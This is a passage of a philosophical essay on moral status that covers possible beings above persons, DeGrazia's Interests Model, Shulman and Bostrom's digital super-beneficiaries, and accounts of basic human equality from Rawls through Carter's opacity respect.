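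He shares Buchanan's doubt that more of our present capacities would be enough for a higher status, so he looks to the origins of our own status. The capacities that people usually cite as its basis, such as self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons, seem to have emerged when several capacities found in animals grew and worked together. If our status arose this way, enhancing several of our capacities together might produce a new capacity.

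It is hard to imagine a capacity that we lack but would still recognise as relevant to moral status. McMahan avoids this problem by starting from things that people already think important.

One of McMahan's examples is free will. Many people have said that humans have a higher status than animals partly because we have free will and they do not. He thinks that most of them meant libertarian free will, which is the power to make choices that earlier causes do not determine. Many philosophers now think that we have only a weaker kind of freedom, which is compatible with determinism, and some think that the libertarian kind makes no sense. But suppose that it does make sense and is important enough to raise a being's status, and that people were wrong only in thinking that humans have it. Supra-persons who had it would then have what was supposed to give humans a higher status than animals,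 and we would lack it.

McMahan's proposal is ingenious, but it does not obviously give us a status between animals and supra-persons. If libertarian free will is what raises a being above animals, and we lack it, then there is only one threshold, with supra-persons above it and both humans and sheep below it. To keep us in the middle, McMahan needs some other capacity, such as self-consciousness, to justify our rank above animals. But if self-consciousness can justify that rank without free will, it is less clear that high status requires free will at all. Most people who became convinced that they lacked libertarian free will would probably decide that their status had never depended on it.

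McMahan's other example starts from empathy, which many people think is relevant to moral agency and perhaps necessary for it. Many philosophers think that a being needs the capacity for moral agency to have the higher status that persons have. Supra-persons might go beyond empathy and actually experience another individual's mental states while self-consciously reflecting on those experiences from their own point of view. A doctor with this ability would feel a patient's pain while considering what to do about it, instead of guessing how bad it was from the patient's face. McMahan says that this would require a divided consciousness, though he regards that as only an extreme case of a fragmentation that we increasingly recognise in ourselves.

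This capacity is new, and it would make her a better moral agent. Buchanan could accept both points and still deny that it raised her status. We do not think people with little empathy have a weaker right to life than people with a great deal, so long as they can understand what they owe to others. If empathy matters because it helps someone be a moral agent, an improved substitute would seem to help her do better what we can already do. McMahan would have to show that it made possible some form of moral agency that we are incapable of, and he does not describe one.

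With his two examples, McMahan answers the complaint that nobody can imagine what a higher status might rest on. Neither example makes it likely that such a status exists, but he claimed only that the idea has "some plausibility, and no incoherence". Agar argues by induction for the stronger claim that higher statuses probably exist.

### How status might rise with capacity

Moral status could rise continuously with the relevant capacities, whatever they are, or it could stop rising for good at some level. Buchanan needs the second possibility, a strong threshold. Douglas's weak threshold is an intermediate possibility, because a large enough gain in capacity beyond it could still raise status. A scale of capacity can have any number of weak thresholds but only one strong threshold, because no gain beyond a strong threshold can raise status.

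Agar admits that weak thresholds are less tidy but says we use them all the time. He imagines a language school that gives new students a Spanish test and places them in an introductory, intermediate or advanced class. The intermediate class includes both students who only just escaped the introductory class and students who only just missed the advanced one. A student moves up only if she improves a great deal. Agar suggests that the whole range of practical reasoning found among human persons may be like the range of Spanish within the intermediate class.

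In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan argues that the features that give beings moral standing come in degrees, so we would expect beings with more of them to count for more unless there is some special explanation why they don't. He accepts that there could therefore be "superior beings" with a higher status than ours, and finds the possibility humbling but not unacceptable. His argument shifts the burden of proof, which Buchanan tried to place on those who think status can rise above the level of persons, to those who think it stops there.

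The same reasoning seems to imply that ordinary adults differ slightly in moral status, since they differ in their psychological capacities. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. He is fairly content to say that the differences would be too small to matter in practice, but he knows that many people will not be. Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, objects that most people believe ordinary adults have the same status, rather than merely wanting to act as if they did. A difference with no practical effect would still contradict that belief. Ouyang argues that Kagan's other suggestion, that moral rules should take account of the limits on what people can know and be motivated to do, fails as well.

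A weak threshold would solve the problem, because status would stay level across the human range and might rise again beyond it. Kagan considers this possibility but finds it hard to see why the range of capacities that humans happen to have would be special. Defenders of a weak threshold can partly answer him by pointing out that the differences among ordinary adults are tiny on a scale that runs from the minimal agency of a fly to the mind of a person and far beyond. A fairly wide level stretch could include all these adults, and its edges need not match the limits of the human range.

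Defenders of this view would still have to explain why moral status ever stays level as capacities improve. Agar's language school has a good reason to divide students into classes, since one teacher cannot easily teach beginners and nearly fluent speakers together, and it could add a class by hiring another teacher. Nobody arranges moral status for a purpose of this kind. McMahan's new capacities would explain the levels better. If status rises only where an important new capacity appears, it will stay level while beings merely get better at using the capacities they already have. Ordinary persons could then be equals even if some other being had a higher status. But this explanation requires a further capacity that matters morally, and McMahan's examples leave it in doubt whether there is one.

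A threshold above personhood would also assign different statuses to beings just above and just below it, even if they differed only slightly. McMahan criticises absolute prohibitions because they attach enormous importance to trivial differences. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, similarly objects that McMahan's own division between persons and other animals associates an insignificant difference in mental capacity with a momentous difference in status. McMahan has responded by proposing an intermediate status, but Ebert argues that this does not solve the problem. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* defends a "moderate discontinuity view", on which crossing a threshold changes a being's status moderately rather than radically.

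McMahan's figures for supra-persons would suit that view well. Even on the largest of them, it would take only twice as many lives to justify killing a supra-person as killing one of us. That gap is much smaller than the one most people see between humans and animals. McMahan reports that most people think it permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save one human. If supra-persons were that far above us, saving one of them might justify killing one of us, and 900 would be far too many to require. A threshold that high would face Ebert's objection in full, because a slight difference in capacity at the edge would decide whether others could take someone's organs.

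## The view that there are no levels of moral status

Philosophers who find every threshold for moral status arbitrary can try to do without thresholds. DeGrazia tentatively proposes the Interests Model, which gives the same moral status to every sentient being, meaning any being that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. On this model, only differences in interests, capacities or circumstances can justify treating a woman differently from a dog. DeGrazia contrasts this with the Respect Model, his name for the mainstream view that persons are nearly inviolable while other sentient beings count for less.

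Others had denied levels of moral status before him. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* discusses two of them. The utilitarian Peter Singer asks us to give equal consideration to the interests of humans and animals. Tom Regan holds that every "subject-of-a-life", a being with beliefs, desires, memory and a sense of the future, has the same status.

Equal consideration applies to comparable interests, those in which two beings have roughly the same thing at stake. *Moral Status*, a 2021 chapter by DeGrazia and Joseph Millum, gives the example of a healthy adult and a healthy cat who are both confined to a house. The adult loses more, because she probably has plans and relationships that she cannot pursue indoors, so her interest in liberty can have more weight. If the two had equally painful burns, their interests in relief would count the same.

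### Rats versus Children and Lifeboat

DeGrazia applies the model to two cases in which nearly everyone favours the humans. In Rats versus Children, rats with diseases extremely harmful to humans have got into a house where a parent lives with two small children. The parent cannot find a safe way to remove the rats unharmed, so kills them as painlessly as possible. DeGrazia thinks this is justified and that almost any defender of animals would agree. This does not show that the children have higher moral status than the rats, because the rats, though innocent, have invaded the house and threaten the family.

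In Lifeboat, four people and a dog are in a sinking boat, and all of them will drown unless one goes overboard. The people sacrifice the dog. The dog is not an invader, and it endangers the others no more than each person does. DeGrazia suggests that the dog has less to lose by dying. If that is why the people may throw it overboard, the justification does not depend on their having a higher moral status.

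This works well for typical passengers. But suppose one of the four is a man of ninety with a few months to live, and the dog is a puppy with a dozen good years ahead. The puppy may have more to lose, yet most people would surely still sacrifice it. A supporter of the model could insist that a few months of a human life contain more value than twelve years of a dog's, though it is hard to see why anyone would believe this except to justify sacrificing the puppy. Or she could accept that the man should be sacrificed instead, which few people will do.

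The explanation of the first case has a similar weakness. If a lost child with an equally dangerous infection wandered into the house, the parent could do a good deal to keep the child away, but hardly anyone would allow killing the child as a last resort. Yet the child is as much of an intruder and a threat as the rats are. In their later chapter, DeGrazia and Millum explain the killing of rodents differently. They say that death harms a rodent much less than it usually harms a person, and that rodents, unlike persons, have no right against being sacrificed for a greater total benefit. DeGrazia first used the rats to show that we need not appeal to a difference in status, but in the later work he uses them to argue for a difference in rights.

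### What the model has in its favour

DeGrazia claims four advantages for the Interests Model. It explains very simply why cruelty to a horse is wrong, since the horse suffers. Nobody can credibly accuse it of resting on intuitions distorted by human self-interest. It does not give babies or people with severe cognitive impairments an inferior status, and it does not rank persons below post-persons. According to DeGrazia, the Respect Model has only the first of these advantages, and the traditional view that animals have no moral status has none.

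The later chapter also argues that someone who thinks a person's pain matters more than a cat's equal pain has to explain why personhood is relevant. It is easy to see why personhood affects how much someone loses by dying, because persons have long-term plans, but much harder to see why it should affect how much the pain of a burn matters.

Common opinion gives this argument some support. McMahan (2021) observes in *Suffering and Moral Status* that most people think the reasons against killing animals are weaker than those against killing persons, but are ambivalent about whether the reasons against making animals suffer are weaker too. We would expect roughly this pattern if people were responding to interests, since a cat normally loses less than a person by dying but may be hurt just as badly by a burn.

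Douglas, who is sympathetic to the Interests Model, denies that the fourth advantage counts in its favor. Our preference that enhanced beings not outrank us is self-interested and is not evidence about what is true. Adopting the model partly to avoid being outranked would invite the charge of bias that the model was supposed to escape. Douglas also doubts that the model would protect us from what we fear. We might worry that hospitals could rightly refuse us basic treatment in order to give enhanced patients sophisticated treatment, or that enhanced citizens could rightly exclude us from their political institutions. Both could be justified without any difference in status if the enhanced had more or stronger interests than we do.

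DeGrazia admits that the model faces a "great challenge" in explaining all the morally important differences between persons and animals, including why paternalism is a serious issue for competent adults but not for dogs. He is inclined to think the model can explain them, but considers the question wide open.

### Sacrificing one person for others

The Interests Model has more trouble explaining why persons are protected from one another than why they take priority over animals. In another version of the surgeon case, the surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and using the visitor's organs. The visitor and each patient have about the same amount to lose, so the model can't appeal to a difference in their interests, and the interests of five people add up to more than those of one. Terrill associates the model with consequentialist values, on which the best total outcome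 decides what we should do. On that reading, the surgeon may kill the visitor even while giving the visitor's life the same weight as each patient's.

The model does not strictly require this. It gives comparable interests equal weight, but a further principle is needed to permit adding them up and sacrificing the smaller sum. Regan, for example, combined equal status with rights. But a further principle is also needed to forbid the surgeon's act. Wilson (2012) made a related complaint in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, a commentary on DeGrazia. Wilson found it unclear that DeGrazia's claims about weighing human against animal interests would follow from his arguments about moral status, even if those arguments were sound.

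In *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that if we always had to sacrifice our own interests whenever this was best overall, we would be "mere sites for the realisation of value", because our interests would matter even though we ourselves did not. Lazar uses this argument to defend people's freedom to do less than the best. He accepts that we are sites of value among other things, so one person's interests must sometimes determine what others ought to do. The visitor can make a similar complaint about the surgeon, who counted everything worth having in the visitor's life but still treated him as a mere site for it.

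DeGrazia and Millum seem to accept that equal consideration is not enough, because they add rights to it. They base these rights on what they call narrative identity, a person's understanding of herself as someone who persists over time and has a life story. Their example is Abe, once a world-class college rower, who has just become a father when his country conscripts him to train for the Olympics far from home. The training would ruin the family life he cares about most, so he has a right to refuse even if the nation would gain more than he would lose. An animal that lives from moment to moment has no such projects. Dogs and two-year-olds have some awareness of their past and future, so DeGrazia and Millum give them rights that are easier to override.

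The authors say that whether this brings back levels of status depends on what "levels of status" means. All sentient beings get equal consideration, but some have protections that others lack. Nozick and McMahan think the most important part of status is how hard it is to justify sacrificing someone, and in that sense there are levels again. The question about post-persons then comes up again too, because a being might have a far richer awareness of its own life than we have of ours.

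### Being outweighed by an equal

Without the added rights, the Interests Model would still give humans some protection from superior beings. A post-person who accepted it could not discount our pain. According to the later chapter, researchers may cause fifty mice moderate pain only if the expected benefits exceed all the harms and costs, and only if no alternative would do better. A post-person who wanted to experiment on us would have to meet at least that standard. If she and a human had equally painful burns and only one dose of painkiller was available, her powers would not give her a stronger claim to it.

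In other cases a post-person might have much more at stake than a human, just as the adult shut in the house has more at stake than the cat. According to *Misadventures of Sentience*, equal consideration seems to move the comparison of value from interests to whole lives. It also reports John Rossi's stronger view that theorists cannot combine equal consideration with unequal status and must give up one of them. Rossi's criticism applies better to theories that openly rank beings than to DeGrazia's. But a human who lost every serious conflict with post-persons might not care much whether she lost because they had higher status or only because they had more at stake.

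Nozick had described an extreme case of this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined "utility monsters", who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than the people who make it lose. Utilitarianism seems to imply that we should all sacrifice ourselves to such a monster, since this would increase the total. This could be so even if the monster had no special status and each unit of its pleasure counted the same as a unit of ours, because it would have so much more pleasure.

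The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that it is difficult to imagine a single life millions of times better than the best human life, but that a large enough population would have the same effect. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds could produce this effect in several ways, including through their numbers. They assume that suitably designed machines could be conscious, and they distinguish two kinds of being that the term "utility monster" tends to conflate. A super-beneficiary is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources. A super-patient has superhuman moral status, so its interests count for more than the same interests in a human.

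A super-beneficiary or a super-patient could have ten times a human's claim to a dose of medicine. The super-beneficiary would gain ten times as much from it, while the super-patient would gain no more than the human but have its gain count ten times as much. The Interests Model rules out super-patients but not super-beneficiaries. Their claims differ only when both have no more at stake than the human, as in the case of the equal burns. The super-patient would still be treated before the human in that case, while a coin toss would decide between the super-beneficiary and the human.

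Shulman and Bostrom concentrate on super-beneficiaries because their possibility is less controversial. Some of their reasons for thinking such beings possible are economic. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. Fast hardware might also allow a mind to live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Other reasons concern the quality of experience. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal affects its reproduction nearly as much, so evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. The designers of a digital mind could make its pleasures as intense as our worst pains.

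They are more cautious about minds with superhumanly strong preferences. In standard decision theory, utilities represent an agent's choices, and multiplying them all by a thousand changes none of those choices. Choices alone therefore cannot show that one agent wants something a thousand times more than another does. Some methods of comparison deal with this by giving each agent's preferences equal influence, which would rule out most super-beneficiaries of this kind. But these methods might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a human being, so few people will want to rely on them.

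### Dividing 101 units of electricity

An example shows how small an advantage a superior being would need. A human and a digital mind share 101 units of electricity a month, which neither owns. Each extra unit does less good than the one before. The human's well-being is the square root of the number of units she gets, so 4 units give her a well-being of 2, and 9 units give her 3. The mind gets ten times as much well-being as the human from the same number of units. They have the same moral status, and a unit of well-being counts equally for both.

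If they split the supply evenly and one unit then moves from the human to the mind, she loses about 0.07 and the mind gains about 0.7. Equal consideration, applied to maximise the total, favours this transfer. It continues to favour transfers until she has 1 unit left and the mind has 100, when she would lose as much from a further transfer as the mind would gain.

| Rule for dividing the supply | Human's units | Mind's units | Human's well-being | Mind's well-being | Total well-being |
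|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Equal shares | 50.5 | 50.5 | 7.1 | 71.1 | 78.2 |
| Strict priority to the worse off | 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Basic equality does not require equal shares, so the human in the first row has not necessarily been treated as an inferior. A patient on dialysis uses far more medical care than her healthy neighbour, and he does not conclude that she outranks him. But she gets more because she is worse off, whereas the digital mind gets more because it is better at enjoying things, even though it is already far better off than the human. We do not usually accept that reason among ourselves. If one of two sisters enjoyed everything ten times as much as the other, their parents would not give her nearly all the pocket money. Human beings get fairly similar benefits from similar resources, so it is easy to overlook that equal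 consideration could lead to very unequal shares.

The example changes if the single superior mind is replaced by a hundred digital minds that each benefit from electricity exactly as the human does. Maximizing total well-being now requires equal shares, so each of the 101 individuals gets 1 unit. The human ends up with the same single unit as before, and total well-being is again 101. She may be just as badly off, but she can hardly complain that the others have not treated her as an equal, as she could when one mind took all the other hundred units. The equality most people care about seems to hold between individuals, but the Interests Model by itself guarantees only that equal amounts of well-being count equally.

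Humans might not survive even if all individuals were treated as equals. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income, often proposed as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. If digital minds had the same claim to it as humans and multiplied quickly, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. Payments designed to benefit everyone equally would go mostly to the digital minds, because the money that kept a human alive for a day could give a digital mind another year.

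### Priority and rights

A defender of the model can reject the rule of greatest total benefit and still deny that there are levels of status, for example by giving priority to the worse off. Strict priority reverses the division of electricity, so that the human gets 100 units and the mind gets 1, although this loses most of the total benefit. A milder version that treats doubling anyone's well-being as equally important would give them equal shares.

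Agar relied on this kind of priority to answer Persson's charge of bias. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, he appealed to a conception of justice from the political philosopher John Rawls that puts the interests of the worst off first. He expected humans to be the worst off in a world they shared with post-persons.

But if all sentient beings have the same status, humans are not the worst off. Kagan points out that egalitarians who deny levels should be troubled by the vast inequality between people and animals, and want to move resources from people in general to mice, snakes, birds, frogs and perhaps flies. If the example had a mouse in place of the human and a human in place of the digital mind, strict priority would give the mouse 100 units and the human 1. Defenders could limit the principle to persons, but they would then have to explain why a mouse's low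 well-being matters less than a human's, which is hard to do without bringing back a difference in status.

Rights are the other obvious remedy, and DeGrazia and Millum's version would protect a human whose organs could save several digital minds or greatly benefit one. Many theories of rights would also let her keep what she already owns. Shulman and Bostrom note that such theories often treat giving away one's possessions as admirable but not required, and forbid others to redistribute them. These protections help her less with the electricity, which nobody owned. Even if no one violated her rights, a super-beneficiary could have a stronger claim to public aid and scarce natural resources. To be sure of enough to live on, she would need a right to a minimum share as well as rights against interference.

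Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that would give 99.99 per cent of all resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. If only total well-being matters, this would be about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think it might also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. They recommend it as a hedge against moral error and a way to avoid conflict, and compare it to the protection societies already give to minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Humans could live very well under such an arrangement, but it would not require anyone to regard them as equals, just as people protect rhinos without regarding them as equals.

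## The view that equality rests on a range property

Most people regard other human beings as their equals, but not rhinos, however much they want to protect rhinos. They usually justify the difference by citing mental capacities that humans have and rhinos lack, such as the ability to reason or act on moral principles. But some human beings reason better than others. If a capacity gives people their status, why don't those with more of it have higher status? Philosophers call this the variations objection to basic equality.

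In *A Defense of Basic Equality*, Lipshitz (2018) has a fictional Professor Rush make the objection. In the city of Knowersville, philosophers have identified the one property that gives a being its moral status, and psychologists have devised a perfectly accurate test for it. A cheap chip attached to the body shows how much the wearer has. Until now every citizen has had one vote and the same rights. Rush tells a public meeting that this was sensible only while nobody could measure the property. If the citizens turn out to differ, he says, those with higher scores should get more votes and better hospitals, and a rescuer who can save only one of two people should save the higher scorer. Some citizens hate the proposal but cannot find the mistake in it.

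The perfect test removes the easiest defence of equal treatment, that officials could never measure such things reliably or without prejudice. In *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, Arneson (1999) doubts that this defence explains what people believe. He says it is undisputed that he is less intelligent and less disposed to be moral than many others, yet he still thinks his right to live as he chooses should count for as much as theirs.

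*Rationality, Equal Status and Egalitarianism* (Christiano 2014) presents the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true: persons' status depends on how much of certain traits they have, persons have those traits to different degrees, and persons have equal status. Rush rejects the third claim. Someone could instead reject the second by arguing that the gap between Einstein and everyone else is negligible compared with the gap between humans and other animals. But a small difference in capacity would still seem to bring a small difference in status, a result that Kagan was fairly content to accept but most people are not. Most defenders of equality therefore reject the first claim, and the political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of how to do so.

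### Rawls's circle

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published 1971), Rawls holds that people owe equal justice to all "moral persons". A moral person has the capacity for a conception of her own good, which she expresses in a plan of life, and the capacity for a sense of justice, a normally effective desire to apply principles of justice and act on them. Each capacity need only reach a certain minimum, and it need not have developed yet, so infants qualify. Rawls thinks the overwhelming majority of human beings qualify, and he does not say whether the rest are therefore excluded from equal justice.

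To show how people with different capacities could be equal, Rawls uses the example of a circle with a radius of one unit. A point at the centre and a point 0.9 units away from it are both inside the circle, and neither is more inside it than the other. Rawls calls being inside the circle a range property. A point either has this property or lacks it, although which of these is true depends on the point's distance from the centre, which can vary.

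In symbols, let *c(x)* be the degree to which a person *x* has the relevant capacity, and let *m* be the minimum. The range property *R(x)* is then

*R(x)* = 1 if *c(x)* ≥ *m*, and *R(x)* = 0 otherwise.

On Rawls's view, status depends only on *R(x)*, which is 1 for anyone whose score *c(x)* reaches the minimum, while on Rush's view status rises with the score itself. Suppose the minimum is 20, Ann scores 35 and Ben scores 90. Ben then has higher status than Ann on Rush's view, but the same status on Rawls's, because both reach the minimum. Raising Ann's score to 60 would not change her status on Rawls's view.

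Rawls gives some weight to the difference between Ann and Ben. He calls a greater capacity for a sense of justice "a natural asset like any other ability". If Ben is exceptionally impartial, he may make a good judge and be entitled to whatever benefits properly go with that office. But he has the same basic rights and liberties as Ann.

Rawls also suspects that people think variations threaten equality because they assume that the right thing to do is to maximise something. If the aim is the greatest total satisfaction, it matters how much satisfaction each person can get, just as it mattered that the digital mind could get ten times as much well-being from electricity as the human could. Justice, as Rawls understands it, does not maximise anything. A sense of justice makes someone a party to fair dealing, and "those who can give justice are owed justice". Similarly, anyone who can follow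 the rules of chess can play, and players do not get extra pieces for understanding the rules better.

### Why the critics are not satisfied

Arneson uses the name "Singer Problem" for the difficulty of giving humans a superior status for their cognitive capacities while keeping them equal to one another. Peter Singer used this problem to challenge the usual belief in human superiority. Arneson compares the Kantian view that rational agency gives all persons the same status with a theory on which height determines moral status and everyone over six feet tall is a first-class citizen. Being over six feet tall is a range property, so everyone who has it has it equally. But if being taller is better, why shouldn't someone seven feet tall outrank someone barely over six? The same question applies to the sense of justice, and Arneson finds that Rawls gives no plausible reason for ignoring differences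 in it above the minimum. Christiano adds that a real threshold would require a large change when a being reached it and only negligible changes afterwards, and that Rawls does not argue for either.

The range property is defined using *c(x)*, a being's score on the underlying capacity, and nothing in the definition prevents status from depending on both the property and the score. There are also as many range properties as there are places to set the minimum. Scoring at least 80 is one of them, and everyone who meets that minimum has it equally. An aristocrat could therefore accept Rawls's point that all points inside a circle are equally inside it, and still choose a higher minimum.

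The circle therefore shows that equal status is consistent with unequal capacities, but not that people have equal status. Rawls seems to have claimed little more. He concludes that there is "no obstacle" to basing equality on a natural capacity, and a page later says that "none of this is literally argument".

One way to avoid the problem is to look for a capacity that has no degrees. Lipshitz explains in *Binary Properties as the Basis of Equality* that this is attractive because everyone who has an all-or-nothing property has it equally. Arneson tests two candidates. One comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who proposed that persons, unlike other agents, have "second-order volitions", meaning that they want some of their desires and not others to move them to act. A smoker has one if she wants to act on her wish to quit and not on her craving. Arneson imagines a deer in heat that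 feels a passing revulsion against its ordinary desire to graze and wills the desire to stop. The deer has a second-order volition, but hardly anyone would call it a person.

His other candidate is the Kantian capacity to set oneself a goal. He imagines a being that sets itself one goal every decade, which is to have lunch. If the capacity has no degrees, this being has it. But when people say that rational beings have dignity, they mean something like the ability to choose sensible goals in the light of complicated reasons, and people have more or less of that. Other all-or-nothing capacities seem likely to fail in the same way, because a capacity simple enough to have no degrees is too simple to explain why persons matter so much.

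Rawls's point about maximising is a stronger defence than his circle analogy. He denies his critics' assumption that a capacity confers status because it is valuable, so that more of it must be more valuable still. He says that his account of equality does not require any assessment of "the intrinsic worth of persons". Similarly, a chess grandmaster's skill is worth more than a beginner's, but the worth of their skill is not why both are allowed to play.

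Christiano thinks that status requires worth. Our duties to other people can be very burdensome, and he does not see what could justify the burden unless people had great worth. Differences in worth would also explain why we owe less to animals than to persons, and still less to plants. He rejects the alternative Bernard Williams suggested, that people matter equally because each has a point of view that others should try to share. A con artist may see things from his victim's point of view very well, but that alone gives him no reason to care about her.

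Some duties clearly do not depend on anyone's moral worth. A man ought to repay his neighbour's loan, for example, because he agreed to. This kind of explanation is plausible for the terms on which people cooperate, which were Rawls's main concern. But it less easily explains why the man may not kill a stranger with whom he will never cooperate, and basic equality has to cover strangers too.

### Capacity as luck

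Rawls's remark about natural assets suggests another reason to ignore variations above the minimum. Ben did nothing to earn the genes and upbringing that gave him a score of 90. Perhaps this luck cannot raise his status above Ann's, just as his race or sex cannot. Floris (2023), in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality*, calls this the contingency argument and attributes it to both Rawls and Christiano.

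Christiano supports this view with an example about music. Two people listen to a Beethoven string quartet. They have had the same education, love music equally and try equally hard to follow the piece, but one has greater rational capacities and gets far more out of it. If greater capacity brought higher status, her greater enjoyment would suit her status, and there would be nothing to regret. But suppose a drug could let the other listener hear as much as she does. Many people would think he ought to have it, and that it might even be unfair to withhold it, though nobody thinks we owe a dog a drug that would make it rational. Christiano infers that we regard differences like the one between the two listeners as differences in talent, for which the less fortunate may deserve a remedy.

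Christiano is not entirely comfortable with this conclusion. If the better listener merely has an unfair share of talent, it would seem to be an improvement to transfer some of it to the other listener, if that were possible. He resists this partly because it would take away part of who she is, but also because her capacities seem to him to deserve a certain respect. He also considers accepting a modest inequality of status. Society would then try to cancel the effects of wealth, strength and beauty on people's well-being, but would let those with greater rational capacities live better by using them. He doubts that any society could adopt this openly, because citizens disagree about who is more rational and many would see any official standard as favouring somebody else. In the end he leans towards treating the differences in capacity as talent.

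Floris objects that luck also decides who reaches the minimum. A child whose brain never develops enough for a sense of justice is unlucky, just as Ann is less lucky than Ben. If luck cannot affect status above the minimum, it is arbitrary to let it affect status at the minimum.

A defender could reply that luck has less influence on whether someone is a person than on how rational they are. Ben could easily have turned out a little less rational, but it would have taken a much greater misfortune for him not to be a person. Floris answers that this would justify giving variations in rationality less weight, not ignoring them, so Ben would still rank slightly above Ann. The reply would also create a new inequality. Two infants might both grow up to be persons, although one was born with a severe cognitive disability and nearly failed to reach the minimum. Her being a person would depend more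 on luck than the other child's, so if luck reduces a property's moral importance, her personhood would count for less.

Christiano instead replies that giving a chimpanzee human reason would replace it with a new kind of being, while making a human being more rational would leave her the same individual. On this view, no person could have failed to be a person, so being one is not a matter of luck. Floris imagines Sara, who can weigh a wide range of moral considerations and has a detailed plan for her life, and another possible world in which her capacities barely reach the minimum. He doubts that the person in that world would still be Sara, and thinks that a defence of equality should not depend on such a disputed question about personal identity. Christiano admits that his reply needs a difficult theory of essences.

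Floris's doubt about Sara seems too strong, since if an accident badly damaged a woman's mind, people would ordinarily say that something terrible had happened to her. But even if Christiano is right about identity, his reply would show only that Ann and Ben could not have lacked the minimum, not why what Ben has beyond it is irrelevant to his status. The example of the two listeners does not show this either. It shows that we already think of them as equals, but does not explain why we are right to.

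### Opacity respect

The political philosopher Ian Carter looks for the explanation in how people ought to treat one another. In "Respect and the Basis of Equality" (2011), he argued that respecting people as persons requires treating them as opaque, a view he defended again in *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021). What he calls opacity respect means not acting on assessments of how well another person's basic capacities for agency work, provided those capacities reach a minimum. They would include the abilities to understand reasons, form and revise plans, and resist temptation.

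People may still be judged on what they do with these capacities. If a woman drives or argues badly, others may tell her so, and if she commits a crime, a court may punish her. But when she votes, the clerk checks only that her name is on the register, and her vote counts the same however well she can weigh the candidates' promises.

Carter thinks that people's dignity as agents requires this restraint. An agent presents herself to others through what she chooses and does, and respecting her as an agent means keeping a certain distance. If the clerk looked behind her choices and graded the abilities that produced them, he would be treating her as a mechanism that works well or badly and ignoring that the choice is hers to make.

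Opacity respect is a response to agency, so it applies only to those who have at least a minimum of it. A nurse who looks after a man with advanced dementia has to find out what he can still understand and decide. If she declined to do so out of respect, she would be neglecting him. But once it is clear that someone has the minimum, the reason not to examine their capacities further applies to them as fully as to anyone else.

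This would supply the reason that Rawls left out. Ann and Ben do differ, but it would be wrong to act on the difference when deciding what they are owed as persons. Others may consider only that both have reached the minimum, which is the range property. In Knowersville, using the chip readings to assign rights would be a mistake even though the readings are accurate.

Christiano objects that Carter's view lets us check whether people's capacities reach the minimum, but not look for further differences that might also matter. Unless we already know that no further difference could affect status, this prohibition seems to beg the question. He also objects that a duty not to look would not make people equals. It would show at most that we must treat them as if they were equals, without knowing their true ranks.

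Carter has since replied to the second objection. He holds that societies construct a person's moral or political status, and that they ought to make it depend on the range property and not directly on the underlying capacities. Range properties are common in social life, and people who attend to them need not deny that the lower-level differences exist. For example, a driving examiner may know that one candidate drove much better than another, but if both passed, there is no hidden fact about which of them is more licensed. If moral status is similar, Ann and Ben have no true ranks for anyone to hide.

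The comparison with a licence also implies that a slave in a slaveholding society did not have equal status, since the society refused to give it to him. Carter can say that the society ought to have given it, and this may be all that most people mean when they call the slave an equal. But his argument then depends entirely on why societies ought to construct status in this way, and so on why people owe one another opacity.

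Carter has had to clarify who owes opacity, and when. Christopher Nathan argued that if only the state owes it, private individuals could still grade one another's capacities and redistribute goods accordingly. If those individuals counted as acting for the state, he argued, they would owe opacity too, and Carter's view would absurdly forbid many everyday judgements about other people's abilities. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (2019), Carter distinguishes two versions of his view. In the first, only the state owes opacity. In the second, individuals owe it about basic capacities for agency, and the state owes it about those and certain less basic capacities. Under the second version, an employer could test an applicant's arithmetic, although the state might not be entitled to grade citizens by theirs.

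Opacity also seems out of place in some situations, as when a doctor has to judge whether a patient understands the operation she is refusing. In *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect* (2022), Carter grants that opacity is appropriate only in some contexts, but argues that these are also the contexts in which we tend to favour treating people as equals. We would expect this if opacity explained equality, but we would also expect it if equality explained opacity, and people thought it right to ignore differences at the polling station because they already believed that voters were equals.

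In *Flexibility of Self-Respect as the Basis of Equality*, Nakamura (2022) objects that Carter does not make clear enough why we must treat people as opaque, and proposes a reason. People can shape their self-respect to fit their own ideals, which allows them to respect themselves as equal moral persons. They themselves conceal their varying capacities to protect how they appear to others, and others ought to go along with it. This explains well why Ann might feel wronged if her score became public, but less well why Ben, who would be delighted to have his published, should not get an extra vote for it.

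### An attitude that does not come in degrees

Floris does not commit himself to opacity respect, but he thinks Carter's argument has the right structure. On his account, variations above the minimum do not matter because we owe a certain moral attitude to anyone who has the capacity that confers status. This attitude must meet three conditions. It must be fitting, as praise is a fitting response to someone who has done something commendable. It must be central enough to what people owe one another to support a commitment as important as equality. And it must be independent, meaning that it does not presuppose that people are equals, since it would be circular to argue that we must respect everyone equally because they are all equals.

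Opacity respect has difficulty meeting each condition. Floris thinks it may be fitting for competent adults but not for children, who have a right to care and education. A teacher cannot keep a respectful distance, because educating a child requires finding out what the child can understand. Floris therefore expects the equality of children to rest on some other attitude.

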